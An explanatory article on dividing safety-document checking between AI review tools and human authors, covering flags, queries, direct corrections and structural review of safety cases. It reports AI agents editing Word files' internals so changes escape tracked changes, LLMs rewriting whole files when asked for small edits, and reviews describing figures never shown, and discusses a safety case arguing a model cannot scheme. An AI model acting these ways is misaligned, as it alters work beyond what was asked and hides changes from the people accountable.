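# How AI review tools and authors divide the checking of safety documents

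## The documents, the people who answer for them and what a review tool does

Organisations that build hazardous systems write documents about how safe those systems are. A reactor builder has to argue that its plant is safe enough to run, an AI developer tells customers what its model can and cannot do, and either may have to explain an accident. An AI review tool is a program that reads a safety document and points out possible mistakes. It is built on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text.

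Nuclear engineers already use AI both to write documents and to check designs. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that the US Department of Energy used it to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. The department says this job takes a team four to six weeks. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) quotes Bill Gates, founder of the reactor company TerraPower, saying on a site tour that his company has AI "check our plans, check our designs". Faster drafting gives experts more text to check each day, which is a large part of the appeal of AI review tools.

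### Three kinds of document

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers also call it an assurance case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. An invented example, for a language model named Larch:

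> Claim: Larch is acceptably safe to answer dosing questions from the staff of one hospital pharmacy. Argument: it refuses requests for dangerous doses, and a pharmacist checks every answer before anyone acts on it. Evidence: the refusal test of 3 March and the pharmacy staffing records.

The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A reviewer inside or outside the company reads the case first, and then a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to build, deploy, buy or license the system. Buhl and colleagues note that nuclear and railway regulators must approve the case before granting a licence.

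Real safety cases are far longer than the Larch example. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Safety engineers keep a case current from early design until the system is retired, and each revision can make one page inconsistent with another. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a formality that rubber-stamps a decision.

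Sometimes it is unclear what decision, if any, a safety document supports. In its public safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer never intended. Six outside reviewers examined the case and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether it had informed the model's release or was a research exercise. Without knowing that, a reviewer has no good way to judge how much a given error matters.

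A model card is a developer's published account of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Developers of the most capable models issue a long form, the system card. Larch's card might read:

> Larch is intended to draft answers for pharmacy staff, never for patients. In testing, it refused 94% of harmful requests (see table). Nobody has tested the model in any language but English.

A model card's main readers are people outside the developer who are deciding whether to build a product on the model, and for which uses. Many cards are of little use to them. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) collected the cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, as they stood in October 2023. Most were incomplete, and some were barely altered copies of other cards, so a sentence in them might describe a different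 model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises most system cards for describing the model but leaving out the controls around it, such as access rules and logging, and calls for a running record of changes between releases.

An incident report is an account of a harmful or unplanned event: what happened, why, and what somebody did about it.

> On 9 May at 14:10, Larch gave a technician a dose figure ten times too high because the model misread a decimal point. The pharmacist on duty caught the error before the medicine left the counter. The team added a range check on 12 May.

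The operator's safety staff read the report to decide whether the system can go back into use and what to repair first. Other users read it to see whether the same thing could happen to them, and a regulator may read it before deciding whether to step in. An error in this report is harder to check than one in a model card, because the team can't repeat the events of the afternoon of 9 May the way it can rerun a refusal test.

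### Who does what

The author writes the text. The evidence holder ran the test or saw the event, and often knows things that are not in the document. The reviewer, human or machine, looks for mistakes. The accountable owner is the named person or body that answers for the document's truth when it is issued, and may also have legal duties.

The evidence holder for Larch's 94% is the engineer who ran the refusal test on 3 March. The evidence holder for the incident is the pharmacist on duty, who works for the hospital and may never see the draft. The author could be a technical writer who saw neither the test nor the incident.

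One person may hold several of these roles. In a small company, the engineer who ran the test may be the only one who understands it, so she writes the card and signs it too. She can answer questions about the figure within a minute, but this becomes a problem when she is also the only reviewer. The DeepMind reviewers say that developers who assess their own argument face confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. Safety engineering has long split the work to deal with these problems. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the developer prepares and reviews its own case, and a certification authority then decides separately whether to accept it.

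A review tool can act as a reviewer but not as the accountable owner of a document. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for writing scientific manuscripts with AI help, separates advisory review from authorising review. The tool recommends, and the human owner of the manuscript accepts, rejects or overrides. Without that separation, one LLM could write a claim and a second could approve it, and the document would look reviewed although no independent person had vouched for it. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory whose team drafts regulatory and safety documents with AI, made the same point to Cowboy State Daily: "Ultimately, you are responsible." He estimated that the tool gets you perhaps 70 to 90% of the way, and said the expert has to examine the result.

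### What the tool does with a draft

The tool reads the draft, and perhaps the records it is based on, compares passages with one another, and returns findings. A finding is one item a reviewer reports, whether or not it proves to be an error.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for published AI papers that follows this pattern. Software first converts the PDF into plain text. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, reads the text and lists objective mistakes such as wrong sums, faulty formulas and contradictions, with the location of each. GPT-5 then rechecks the list, drops the items that look false and marks those that could change a paper's results. A smaller model sorts the findings by type, and a last step proposes a correction or reports that it has none. In one paper, the checker found that the text on page 5 gave the number of optimisation steps as 500,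 while a table on page 10 gave it as 1,000. Checking a paper costs less than half a dollar.

Review tools can also compare one document with another. In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025), an LLM reformats related design documents to separate headings from values, then looks for mismatched ID numbers, labels and preconditions. It checks in both directions because it can find an item missing from one document only by starting from the other.

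Any of these steps can lead the checker to report an error that does not exist. In one paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked, the conversion to text dropped a square-root sign, and the checker reported a correct formula as wrong. Another paper used the letter Z for a quantity that most of the field writes differently. The checker objected even though the paper defined Z properly, probably because it followed the usual convention in its training data instead of the paper's definition. An LLM also composes its findings from patterns in what it has read, so it can fluently describe a typical flaw that is not there. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models review papers without their figures, and half of those reviews described the figures anyway.

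A review tool can miss a false sentence because false sentences usually read as smoothly as true ones. The error shows only when the tool compares the sentence with another passage, which may be forty pages away, and the model may not make that comparison. When Yu and colleagues told four LLMs to list every duplicated label in a set of assurance cases, the models still left some out.

A review tool can find more errors when it has the records as well as the draft. With the draft alone, it can catch contradictions within the text and sometimes claims that conflict with what the model learned in training. Bianchi and colleagues' checker, which had no search function, flagged a paper that had overstated the size of a well-known dataset a hundredfold. But the model can't have learned the result of the 3 March refusal test in training. If the engineer typed 94% where the log has 91%, and the card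 repeats 94% throughout, the draft is consistent and the mistake can be found only by checking the log. Outside reviewers often don't have such records. The DeepMind reviewers had no access to any hazard analyses or derived safety requirements behind the case, because the company had not published them with it.

A review tool can have the right records and still use them badly. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from published sources and had an LLM check the table against those sources. The LLM accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates, missed whole columns that had been swapped, and cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries. That test was small, but drafting tools show a similar weakness. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a tool that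 wrote 48 cards from the models' own documentation, and a jury found only 26 of them free of incorrect sections. More input can even make the results worse. Alharbi's two models caught fewer errors when they also had the figures than when they had only the text.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose Larch's model card contains ten errors. The tool returns eight findings, six of which are real errors. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real errors, here six of eight, or 75%. Recall is the share of the real errors in the document that the reviewer finds, here six of ten, or 60%. The two false findings waste the author's time, and the four missed errors remain in the published card.

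Precision is easier to measure than recall, since a person can go through the findings one by one. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 findings this way and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They judged the findings themselves, and their sample held only papers in which the checker had already reported something potentially serious. Measuring recall requires knowing every error in the document, and normally nobody does. Researchers usually get round this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors. The same team put 90 of them into copies of its own papers, and the checker found 60.0%.

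Other tests have given lower figures. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions after confirming that each was detectable. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of them, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check numbers and figures. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) reports that a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached a recall of 0.52 on national standards documents, compared with 0.83 for human reviewers. These tests used different documents and kinds of error, so their results do not rank the tools, but they do show that a tool's failure to find errors is weak evidence that a document has none. For assurance cases, Yu and colleagues could not calculate precision or recall because no public answer key exists, so they relied on a human assessor's ratings of the reviews.

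Such studies can also use the same term differently, so it helps to check definitions before comparing them. A false positive normally means an alarm with no error behind it, but *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) uses the term for a real error that the tool failed to catch.

### Flag, query and direct correction

The model card's sentence "Larch refused 94% of harmful requests" doesn't match the table beneath it, which lists 455 refusals out of 500 requests, or 91%. The tool has detected the mismatch and can do one of three things.

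- A flag marks the passage and states what seems wrong, without proposing new text: "The text has 94%. The table has 455 of 500, or 91%."
- A query asks the author a question whose answer decides whether there is an error and what the right text is: "Does the 94% leave out any of the 500 requests? If so, which ones, and why?"
- A direct correction changes the text itself, with or without showing the change. The sentence now reads "Larch refused 91% of harmful requests".

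The correction looks like the most helpful of the three and may well be right, but it could also introduce an error. Suppose a server fault stopped 16 of the 500 requests from reaching the model. Larch then refused 455 of the 484 requests it received, or 94%, so the author's figure was correct and the card only lacked a note about the 16 failed requests. The tool has replaced the true refusal rate with one that counts server faults as harmful answers. Because the text and table now agree, the next reviewer has no reason to check the figure. If the tool made the change without flagging it, the author may not check either. Even if the change is visible, the author may accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

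Only the run log or the engineer who ran the test can settle the matter. The same problem arises with the paper that gives 500 steps in its text and 1,000 in its table. The numbers clearly contradict each other, but neither passage shows which is right. In practice, too, a tool can find an error without knowing how to fix it. Bianchi and colleagues' checker proposed repairs for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and human reviewers judged 157 of those repairs correct and adequate. If the checker had been allowed to edit the text, about one in four of the repairs it inserted would have been faulty or incomplete, even though it had correctly identified the mistakes.

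A misspelt name in the same card can be corrected without consulting an engineer or a log. The practical question is therefore which errors a tool may correct by itself, which it should only flag or ask about, and who is responsible for the resulting wording.

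## Choosing whether the tool should flag, ask or correct

The right action depends on what is needed to correct the error. The text alone is enough to correct a misspelt name. To correct a wrong number, somebody may have to open a record, such as a results file. Some corrections depend on a fact that only the author has, such as which test the team ran. Others depend on a judgement, such as how large a risk is, and no file contains the answer.

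One document can contain all of these. The AI developer Anthropic corrected the system card for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 twice in June 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists a switch to American spelling, a wrong test setting, a mistaken account of how the company graded some runs, and a risk rated "low" in the summary that should have been rated "very low".

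| What settles the error | Example | Default action | When to depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | "Lrach" for "Larch" | Direct correction, visible to the author | Flag it inside quotations, drug names, numbers and units |
| The text plus a record | The card has 94%, the log has 91% | Flag, with the record's value and location | Correct it if the owner has named that record as the source of that figure |
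| Knowledge only the author has | 500 steps in the text, 1,000 in a table | Query to the person who ran the test | Flag it as unresolved if nobody can answer |
| Judgement | "Low" in one place, "very low" in another | Flag or query to the accountable owner | Never correct it directly |

The length of an edit doesn't reliably show which row of this table it belongs in. Deleting "not" from a sentence about dosing is as small an edit as deleting "the", but it reverses the advice. If it is unclear which row applies, the tool should use the lower one, because a wrong edit may stay in the document permanently, while an unnecessary question takes the author only a minute or two.

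### Errors the text can settle

Bianchi and colleagues' checker found a good example of a mistake that readers can spot and correct without looking outside the paper. The text discussed panels (a) to (d) of Figure 7, which had no panels, but it was plainly about the panels in Figure 2.

When the author would almost certainly make the same edit, the tool should correct the error and show the author what it changed. Asking first takes up the author's time and attention. If the tool sends forty questions about commas, the author may skim past the one about the refusal rate.

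The argument against automatic correction is that some errors only look simple. Suppose Larch's card has the word "hydralyzine". The nearest correct spelling is hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, but the author may have meant hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. A link with "https" typed twice is easy to repair, but a link to a page that has moved could need a new address or a different source. A tool that converts a whole document to American spelling will also change the title of a British report, so it no longer matches the original.

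For this reason, the accountable owner should give the tool a short list of edits it may make. Telling it to "fix anything minor" is riskier, because the tool then has to judge what is minor. When Bianchi and colleagues tested this judgement, their human reviewers rated 86 of 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The checker had rated 24 of those 86 as minor, including a false statement about matrices inside a formal result. The human reviewers also disagreed about some ratings, so the distinction is not always clear to people either.

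### Errors a record can settle

If Larch's card lists 94% for the refusal test and the test log has 91%, there is a good case for letting the tool correct the card. The log is the evidence, the card is a copy, and people make mistakes when they copy numbers. The tool can also do this for every figure in a 200-page card, which few authors would do by hand.

But the tool may have the wrong log. The team might have run the refusal test again in April on different hardware, and both results could be genuine. When Anthropic reran a test of how much its models could speed up the training of a small model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved a speedup of 35.52 times, compared with 22.33 in the original analysis. A tool that "corrected" an old card with the new figure would add a result that nobody had when the card was written.

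The tool should therefore flag the figure and give the record's value, the file name and the date of the run, so the author can quickly see whether it is the right file. Direct correction becomes reasonable once the owner has declared which file is the source for the figure. An ordinary program can then copy the number across, so an LLM does not need to retype it.

Correcting a number can also make other sentences wrong. Suppose the card adds that "roughly one harmful request in seventeen gets through", which fits a refusal rate of 94%. At the corrected rate of 91%, the figure should be one in eleven, but a search for "94" won't find that sentence.

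Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, measured how well LLMs deal with this problem. He generated artificial research papers in which he knew which sentences depended on which facts. He then told the models to change one fact, such as the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80, and checked whether they also revised the sentences that depended on it. The models almost always updated sentences that repeated the number. They did much worse on phrases such as "neither tiny nor sprawling", which described the old dataset but not the new one. On 461 passages of this harder kind, the best system, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 70.5% of the time and the weakest 14.8%. In most of the failures Kruthof examined, the model had left the old sentence unchanged.

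In this test, asking Opus 4.7 to write a plan before editing lowered its score to 55.5%, and Kruthof could not determine why.

Kruthof also used an LLM to classify the paragraphs of 199 real papers from April 2026, and it found at least one descriptive claim that rested on a number in 37.2% of the papers. These papers were all about language technology, and Kruthof warns against applying the benchmark's results to fields such as medicine without further testing. Still, safety documents are full of words like "rarely" and "most" that somebody chose with a number in mind. Whenever a figure changes, the tool should flag sentences that may depend on it. The author should also look for them, since even the best system missed nearly a third.

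### Errors only the author can settle

The paper that gives 500 optimisation steps in its text and 1,000 in a table certainly contains an error, but the tool can't tell from the paper which number is correct, so it should ask the author. The author may have changed the setting and forgotten to update the text, or the table may be left over from an earlier experiment.

When the tool asks a question, the wording matters. A busy author can easily answer yes to "Should this be 1,000?" without looking anything up. The tool should instead quote both passages and ask, "How many steps did the reported runs use, and where is that recorded?" The question should go to whoever holds the evidence, who may not be the author. A technical writer can't say why 16 requests are missing from Larch's refusal test, but the engineer who ran it probably can. The tool should also search the records first so it doesn't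 ask her for something already in the log.

The main argument against queries is that they are the slowest option. The engineer may be on holiday when the card is due, or she may have forgotten the answer and offer a guess that then looks like a confirmed fact. But if the tool corrects the card directly, it is also guessing, with less information than the engineer has. If nobody can answer, the card should state that the number of steps is uncertain, or leave out the result.

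### Judgements: "low" or "very low"

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, assesses alignment risk, which here means the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models lead to significant harm. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" in Section 2.4, but "low" in the executive summary. On 25 June it changed the summary to "very low". The changelog lists the reason as "to match Section 2.4" but does not record how anyone noticed the mismatch.

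A review tool given the uncorrected card could detect this error from the text alone, because the two passages describe the same risk in different words. Deciding which wording is correct is much harder, although there are clues.

One clue that "very low" is the intended wording is that it appears more often, at the beginning and end of Section 2.4 and again in the summary of findings on page 16. But an author may have copied one passage from another, in which case the three appearances are only one piece of evidence. Another clue is that Section 2.4 contains the reasoning, and a summary should agree with the section it summarises. That assumption is usually sound, but it fails if the assessors change their minds late and someone updates only the summary.

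The tool could also check older documents. According to Section 2.4, the assessment had not changed since the card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. From that card, the tool could confirm Anthropic's earlier conclusion, but not that the company still held it about a more capable model.

All these clues point to "very low", which is also the wording the eventual correction used. A tool that edited the summary on its own would have produced the right words, but it would also have lowered the risk level Anthropic publicly claimed without anyone at Anthropic deciding to. Changing Section 2.4 to "low" would have raised the claimed level in the same way. Either edit would have removed the contradiction, which was the only sign that somebody needed to make a decision.

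The difference between "low" and "very low" matters because elsewhere in the card, Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low". Someone who read both that passage and the uncorrected summary could reasonably have concluded that the company rated the two risks the same. A tool that replaced every "low" with "very low" for consistency would have done worse, because it would have changed the weapons assessment too.

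The tool should put a question to the person who answers for the assessment:

> The executive summary describes alignment risk as "low". Sections 2.1.2.1 and 2.4 describe it as "very low". Which is the current assessment?

At Anthropic, that person appears to be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on how a new model affects the company's published risk analysis. Asking is worthwhile, even if it seems fussy when the answer is so likely, because the question takes one message to answer before publication, whereas the wrong word may have been public for as long as 16 days.

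If a document contains only one judgement and the tool finds evidence that casts doubt on it, such as test results that seem inconsistent with "very low", the tool should flag that evidence and leave the wording alone. Kruthof made a similar choice even for a benchmark of automatic editing, leaving out edits that weaken a claim because a model might reasonably refuse to make them silently.

### How often a tool's fixes are right

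Bianchi and colleagues give the best available figures for what would happen if a checker applied its own repairs. They told the detector to look only for mistakes with a clear right answer and to ignore matters such as novelty and writing quality. They told the fixer, which proposes repairs, to offer concrete corrections when a change was clearly safe, such as correcting a wrong reference or an obvious typo, and otherwise to reply "No immediate fix".

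The fixer already had an instruction to hold back, and it proposed no fix for 33 of the 240 confirmed mistakes in this part of the study. These were typically contradictions that were hard to resolve or problems that needed a major rewrite. Even so, 50 of the fixes it did propose were wrong or incomplete, so it evidently should have held back more often.

Some of the fixes were impressive. In one proof, an author had left out an absolute value and written an equals sign where only "less than or equal to" was justified. The fixer corrected both errors, which made the proof valid.

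The paper's abstract gives the fix rate as 75.8% "of the identified mistakes", which is easy to misread because the figure is 157 of the 207 proposed fixes. The fixer repaired 65.4% of all 240 mistakes.

These rates cover only real mistakes. In a live document, the fixer would also work on false findings, changing text that was already correct. The researchers checked 316 findings and rejected 53, or 16.8%. They did not score the fixes for the rejected findings, so the table below assumes that the fixer offers a fix for these as often as it does for real mistakes.

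| What happens to 100 findings | Number | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistake, right fix | 54.4 | 83.2 × 157/240 |
| Real mistake, wrong or incomplete fix | 17.3 | 83.2 × 50/240 |
| Real mistake, no fix offered | 11.4 | 83.2 × 33/240 |
| Sound passage altered | 14.5 | 16.8 × 207/240 |
| Sound passage left alone | 2.3 | 16.8 × 33/240 |

The fixer could alter anywhere from 0 to 16.8 sound passages, depending on how it handles false findings. In one paper from the study, for example, an algorithm used indentation to show which "else" belonged to which "if". The conversion to plain text lost the indentation, and the checker attached the "else" to the wrong condition. A fix based on that reading would have changed what the algorithm does.

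On these figures, automatic fixing still reduces the total number of mistakes in the 100 passages from about 83 to about 43. If every mistake did equal harm, it would make sense to let the tool edit everything.

However, about 32 of the remaining mistakes would now be in the tool's own wording, and the edit may have removed the contradiction that would have exposed them, as with Larch's refusal rate. The figures also come from AI papers in which the checker had already reported something potentially serious. Nobody has published the same measurements for safety cases or incident reports, and a newer model might do better or worse.

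### When to skip the author's check

An author who checks every edit will catch many of the bad ones, but checking takes time. There is a simple rule for deciding whether it is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that a change is wrong, *L* the cost of leaving a wrong change in the document, and *c* the cost of checking one change. Skip the check only if

> *p* × *L* < *c*

Suppose checking a change takes 3 minutes, and a wrong change leads to 600 minutes of work finding the error, correcting the card and writing to everyone who used the figure. Then *p* must be below 3/600, or 0.5%, so more than 99.5% of the tool's changes must be right.

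The fixes in the table fall far short of this. Of roughly 86 edits per 100 findings, 32 are wrong, so *p* is about 37%. If a check takes 3 minutes, skipping it makes sense only when a wrong change wastes less than about 8 minutes. For ordinary misspellings, if one correction in 1,000 is wrong, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes even when a mistake wastes the full 600, so a 3-minute check isn't worthwhile.

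The team should estimate *p* separately for each kind of edit. A tool that correctly fixes thousands of typos could have an excellent average and still get a third of its changes to refusal rates wrong. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of changes are wrong, a team would need to examine about 600 changes and find no mistakes. Few developers have that many examples of one kind of edit in a safety document.

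The rule assumes that the author always notices a wrong change. If she notices only 80% of them, the check prevents 80% of the loss, and the threshold for *p* rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Skipping the check therefore becomes easier to justify as authors get worse at checking, although the wrong changes they miss stay in the document whether or not they check. If authors can't reliably spot a certain kind of wrong edit, the tool probably shouldn't make it.

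The rule also treats all losses as if they fell on the same person. Skipping a check saves the author 3 minutes, but a wrong dose limit could injure a patient who had no say in the decision. Some losses can't sensibly be measured in minutes. It would be hard to name a value of *L* for a company's public statement about catastrophic risk, and a team that would have to invent one should ask the owner instead.

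Finally, the rule compares an edit that somebody checks with one that nobody checks, but the tool could also make no edit and leave the original error in place. If the author has no time to check anything, that may be the real alternative to an unchecked edit. A flag is then often the best compromise, because it warns the next reader without changing the text.

### Damage to the rest of the document

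So far, *p* has covered only the passage that the tool is meant to change. An LLM can also alter other parts of the document while making an edit.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task came with a reverse task. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so any difference is damage. The researchers put each document through ten round trips, or 20 edits.

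After the first round trip, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) preserved between 94% and 97% of the content. After 20 edits, they had lost about 25% of it on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models.

Laban and colleagues found that a model would often complete several rounds almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. Such failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. About 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had such a failure within the first two edits. A tool can therefore pass several spot checks and then ruin a table. The best models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, so the damaged document may still look complete.

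The damage was greater in long documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of a document of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) but only 60% of one with 10,000 tokens, or perhaps 15 to 20 pages. A large safety case can be many times longer.

The test's tasks were much more demanding than correcting a typo because they involved reorganising whole documents. The models did better on local changes than on splitting, merging and sorting. Results have also improved quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are newer than all the models tested.

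*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller edits. Six AI agents each had to reformat one object in a Word document, such as a heading or a table, without changing anything else. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left everything else alone in 90.6% of tasks, the highest rate, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 55.7%, the lowest. The unwanted changes affected text as well as formatting. The benchmark doesn't measure how much each change mattered.

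Giving a model the means to change only the words in question may not stop it from rewriting the whole file. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and for running code, which would have let them make small edits. All four did worse than without the tools, by about 6 points on average. They had to process much more text, and they often rewrote whole files anyway. The researchers describe their setup as basic, and a better one might help. Still, it seems unwise to rely on a model to choose small edits, so a review tool should have no means of rewriting the whole file.

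### The case for letting the tool edit

There is still a case for letting tools make some corrections, because manual editing is slow and produces mistakes of its own. Ding and colleagues gave nine people the same Word tasks as the agents. The typical edit took them a little over four minutes, and they got every detail right in 42.5% of cases, compared with 60.2% for the best agent. People usually made each change properly but missed some of the changes needed. Software ought to be better at this sort of repetitive work.

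If the tool may only flag errors, many small ones will also go uncorrected. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 published, peer-reviewed papers, and it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes in each. Perhaps one in six of those reports was false, but that still leaves several real errors per paper, most of them minor. An author facing a deadline may deal with the two flags that look serious and ignore the rest. In a safety document, even a small error can cause trouble, since a wrong cross-reference might send an engineer to the wrong hazard table.

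People usually answer worries about direct correction with tracked changes, the word-processor feature that shows each edit beside the original text and lets the author reject it. This works well for spelling and cross-references because the author can scan a page of small edits in a few seconds. That reduces *c* to almost nothing and makes it worthwhile to check edits that would not justify 3 minutes each.

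Tracked changes protect the author only if they include every change. Some of Ding and colleagues' agents bypassed Word, unpacked the file and edited the code inside it. This sometimes broke the file, or Word silently discarded the edits. An agent working this way could also alter a sentence without leaving a tracked change.

It is safer to split the job between an LLM and an ordinary program. The LLM returns a list of corrections, each with the old words, the new words and the location. The program applies the ones on the owner's approved list as tracked changes. It then compares the complete text before and after, and rejects the new version if it finds any other difference. A model looking at the pages should not do this comparison. When Ding and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 screenshots of documents before and after an edit, it found only 35.1% of the formatting changes.

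A correction can still be wrong under this arrangement. The author can see the change and reverse it, but that protection is much weaker after publication. By then a hospital may have set its own dosing rules from the card, and restoring the old sentence in the file won't change those rules.

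## Checking the argument of a safety case

A safety case can fail to show that a system is safe even if every number and cross-reference in it is right. For example, genuine test results may have little bearing on the claim they are supposed to support. To find a fault like this, a reviewer has to check each step of the reasoning from the evidence to the main claim.

### Claims, argument steps and evidence

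A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "this pump is acceptably safe for hospital use". The author breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. In an argument step, the author explains why the narrower claims together justify the broader one.

These steps are hard to find in several hundred pages of prose, and Yu and colleagues note that some reviewers end up checking mainly the presentation. Many engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is the goal structuring notation (GSN), in which a rectangle holds a claim (a "goal"), a parallelogram holds an argument step (a "strategy") and a circle holds a piece of evidence (a "solution"). Arrows show what supports what. Other symbols record context and assumptions, and a small hollow diamond marks a part that the author hasn't developed yet.

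Suppose Larch's developer wants to let the model run commands on a pharmacy computer, where until now it has only answered questions. The hospital asks whether Larch could use this to get into patient records. Written out as text, part of the new safety case might be:

- G1 (goal): Larch cannot break into the hospital's patient records.
- C1 (context): Larch can run commands on one pharmacy computer.
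- S1 (strategy): If Larch cannot break into a copy of the records system, it cannot break into the real one.
- G2 (goal): Larch cannot break into the copy.
- Sn1 (solution): The log of 2 June, which shows 20 failed attempts.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, its evidence, or the step from one to the other. The Larch argument could face one of each:

- Against the claim: in May, Larch opened a patient's record during a demonstration, using a password it found in a shared folder.
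- Against the evidence: the copy was offline during 8 of the 20 attempts, so Larch had nothing to break into.
- Against the inference: each attempt lasted ten minutes, but in the pharmacy Larch will run all day.

If the story about the password is true, G1 is false. The other two defeaters remove the grounds for saying that Larch can't break in, without showing that it can.

A defeater against the inference is the easiest to overlook because every sentence in the argument may be true. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted defeaters from published safety arguments and their own work on drones into seven broad categories. They class the claim that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault as arguing from ignorance, since a lack of known faults may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

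A failed test of a dangerous ability has the same weakness. It is good evidence only if the team can show that the test would have revealed the ability. For Larch, the team could ask a security expert to attack the same copy with the same ten-minute limit. If the expert can't get in either, Larch's failure shows very little.

Most safety cases argue for their main claim, but some engineers prefer eliminative argumentation. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes this method as refuting every reason why the main claim could be false. The safety case's author writes these reasons, called defeaters, into the diagram and tries to answer them. Any left unanswered stay there as residual risks, where the person deciding whether to use the system can see them.

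### Checking the structure by rule

The GSN standard sets out four stages of review. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that its parts connect properly, checks that a reader could understand it without guessing, and then tries to defeat it. The stages get harder, and each depends on the ones before it. For example, there is little point in challenging the evidence for G1 before knowing which evidence is meant to support it.

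Much of the structural check follows simple rules. Every goal needs support, no two elements may have the same label, and no claim may rest on itself. If the diagram is stored as data, an ordinary program can apply these rules and give the same answer every time. An LLM is more useful when the argument exists only as prose, or when a link is present but makes no sense.

In November 2025, Yu and colleagues published the main experiment on LLM review of whole assurance cases. They turned the standard's four stages into written criteria and gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four cases to review, using a fifth as a worked example. The cases covered driving systems, a drug pump and a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against each criterion five times with each of three kinds of prompt, for a total of 960 reviews. Two of the researchers agreed on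 how to rate the reviews, and one of them then rated all 960 on scales from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

With a plain prompt, the models mostly gave generic advice. They did better when the prompt told them to find an issue, describe it and suggest an improvement. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score, 1.95 (lower is better), when the prompt included both these steps and the worked example. But when it used this prompt to try to defeat the arguments, its reviews were much more informative than useful, scoring 1.1 for informativeness and 3 for usefulness.

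In the drug pump's safety case, the label G3 appears on two goals, "Overinfusion is mitigated" and "Underinfusion is mitigated". DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first has nothing beneath it. Gemini reported that both goals lacked support, although the second has evidence, probably because they share a label. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in one of its reviews of this case, but a program that counts labels would find them every time.

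Three of the models spotted elements that broke the standard's labelling rules when given a plain prompt, but sometimes missed them when given a longer prompt with detailed instructions. All four models objected to references to outside documents they had not been given, so a tool should ask where such a document is before reporting that evidence is missing.

Yu and colleagues also had the models grade the quality of each case. The models' average grades were similar, but their individual grades agreed about as often as chance would predict. A developer should therefore not rely on a grade from one of these models to decide whether a case passes.

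Even a structural error can be risky to correct automatically. If two goals are labelled G3 and the tool renumbers the second, a reference to "G3" on another page could have meant either goal. The tool should flag the duplicate and list every place that uses the label.

Missing links between elements of a case need the same care. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained a different kind of AI model to predict which elements should connect. It scored about 0.76, meaning that it would rank a real link above a false one about 76% of the time. That is reliable enough to suggest where an engineer should look, but not to redraw the diagram.

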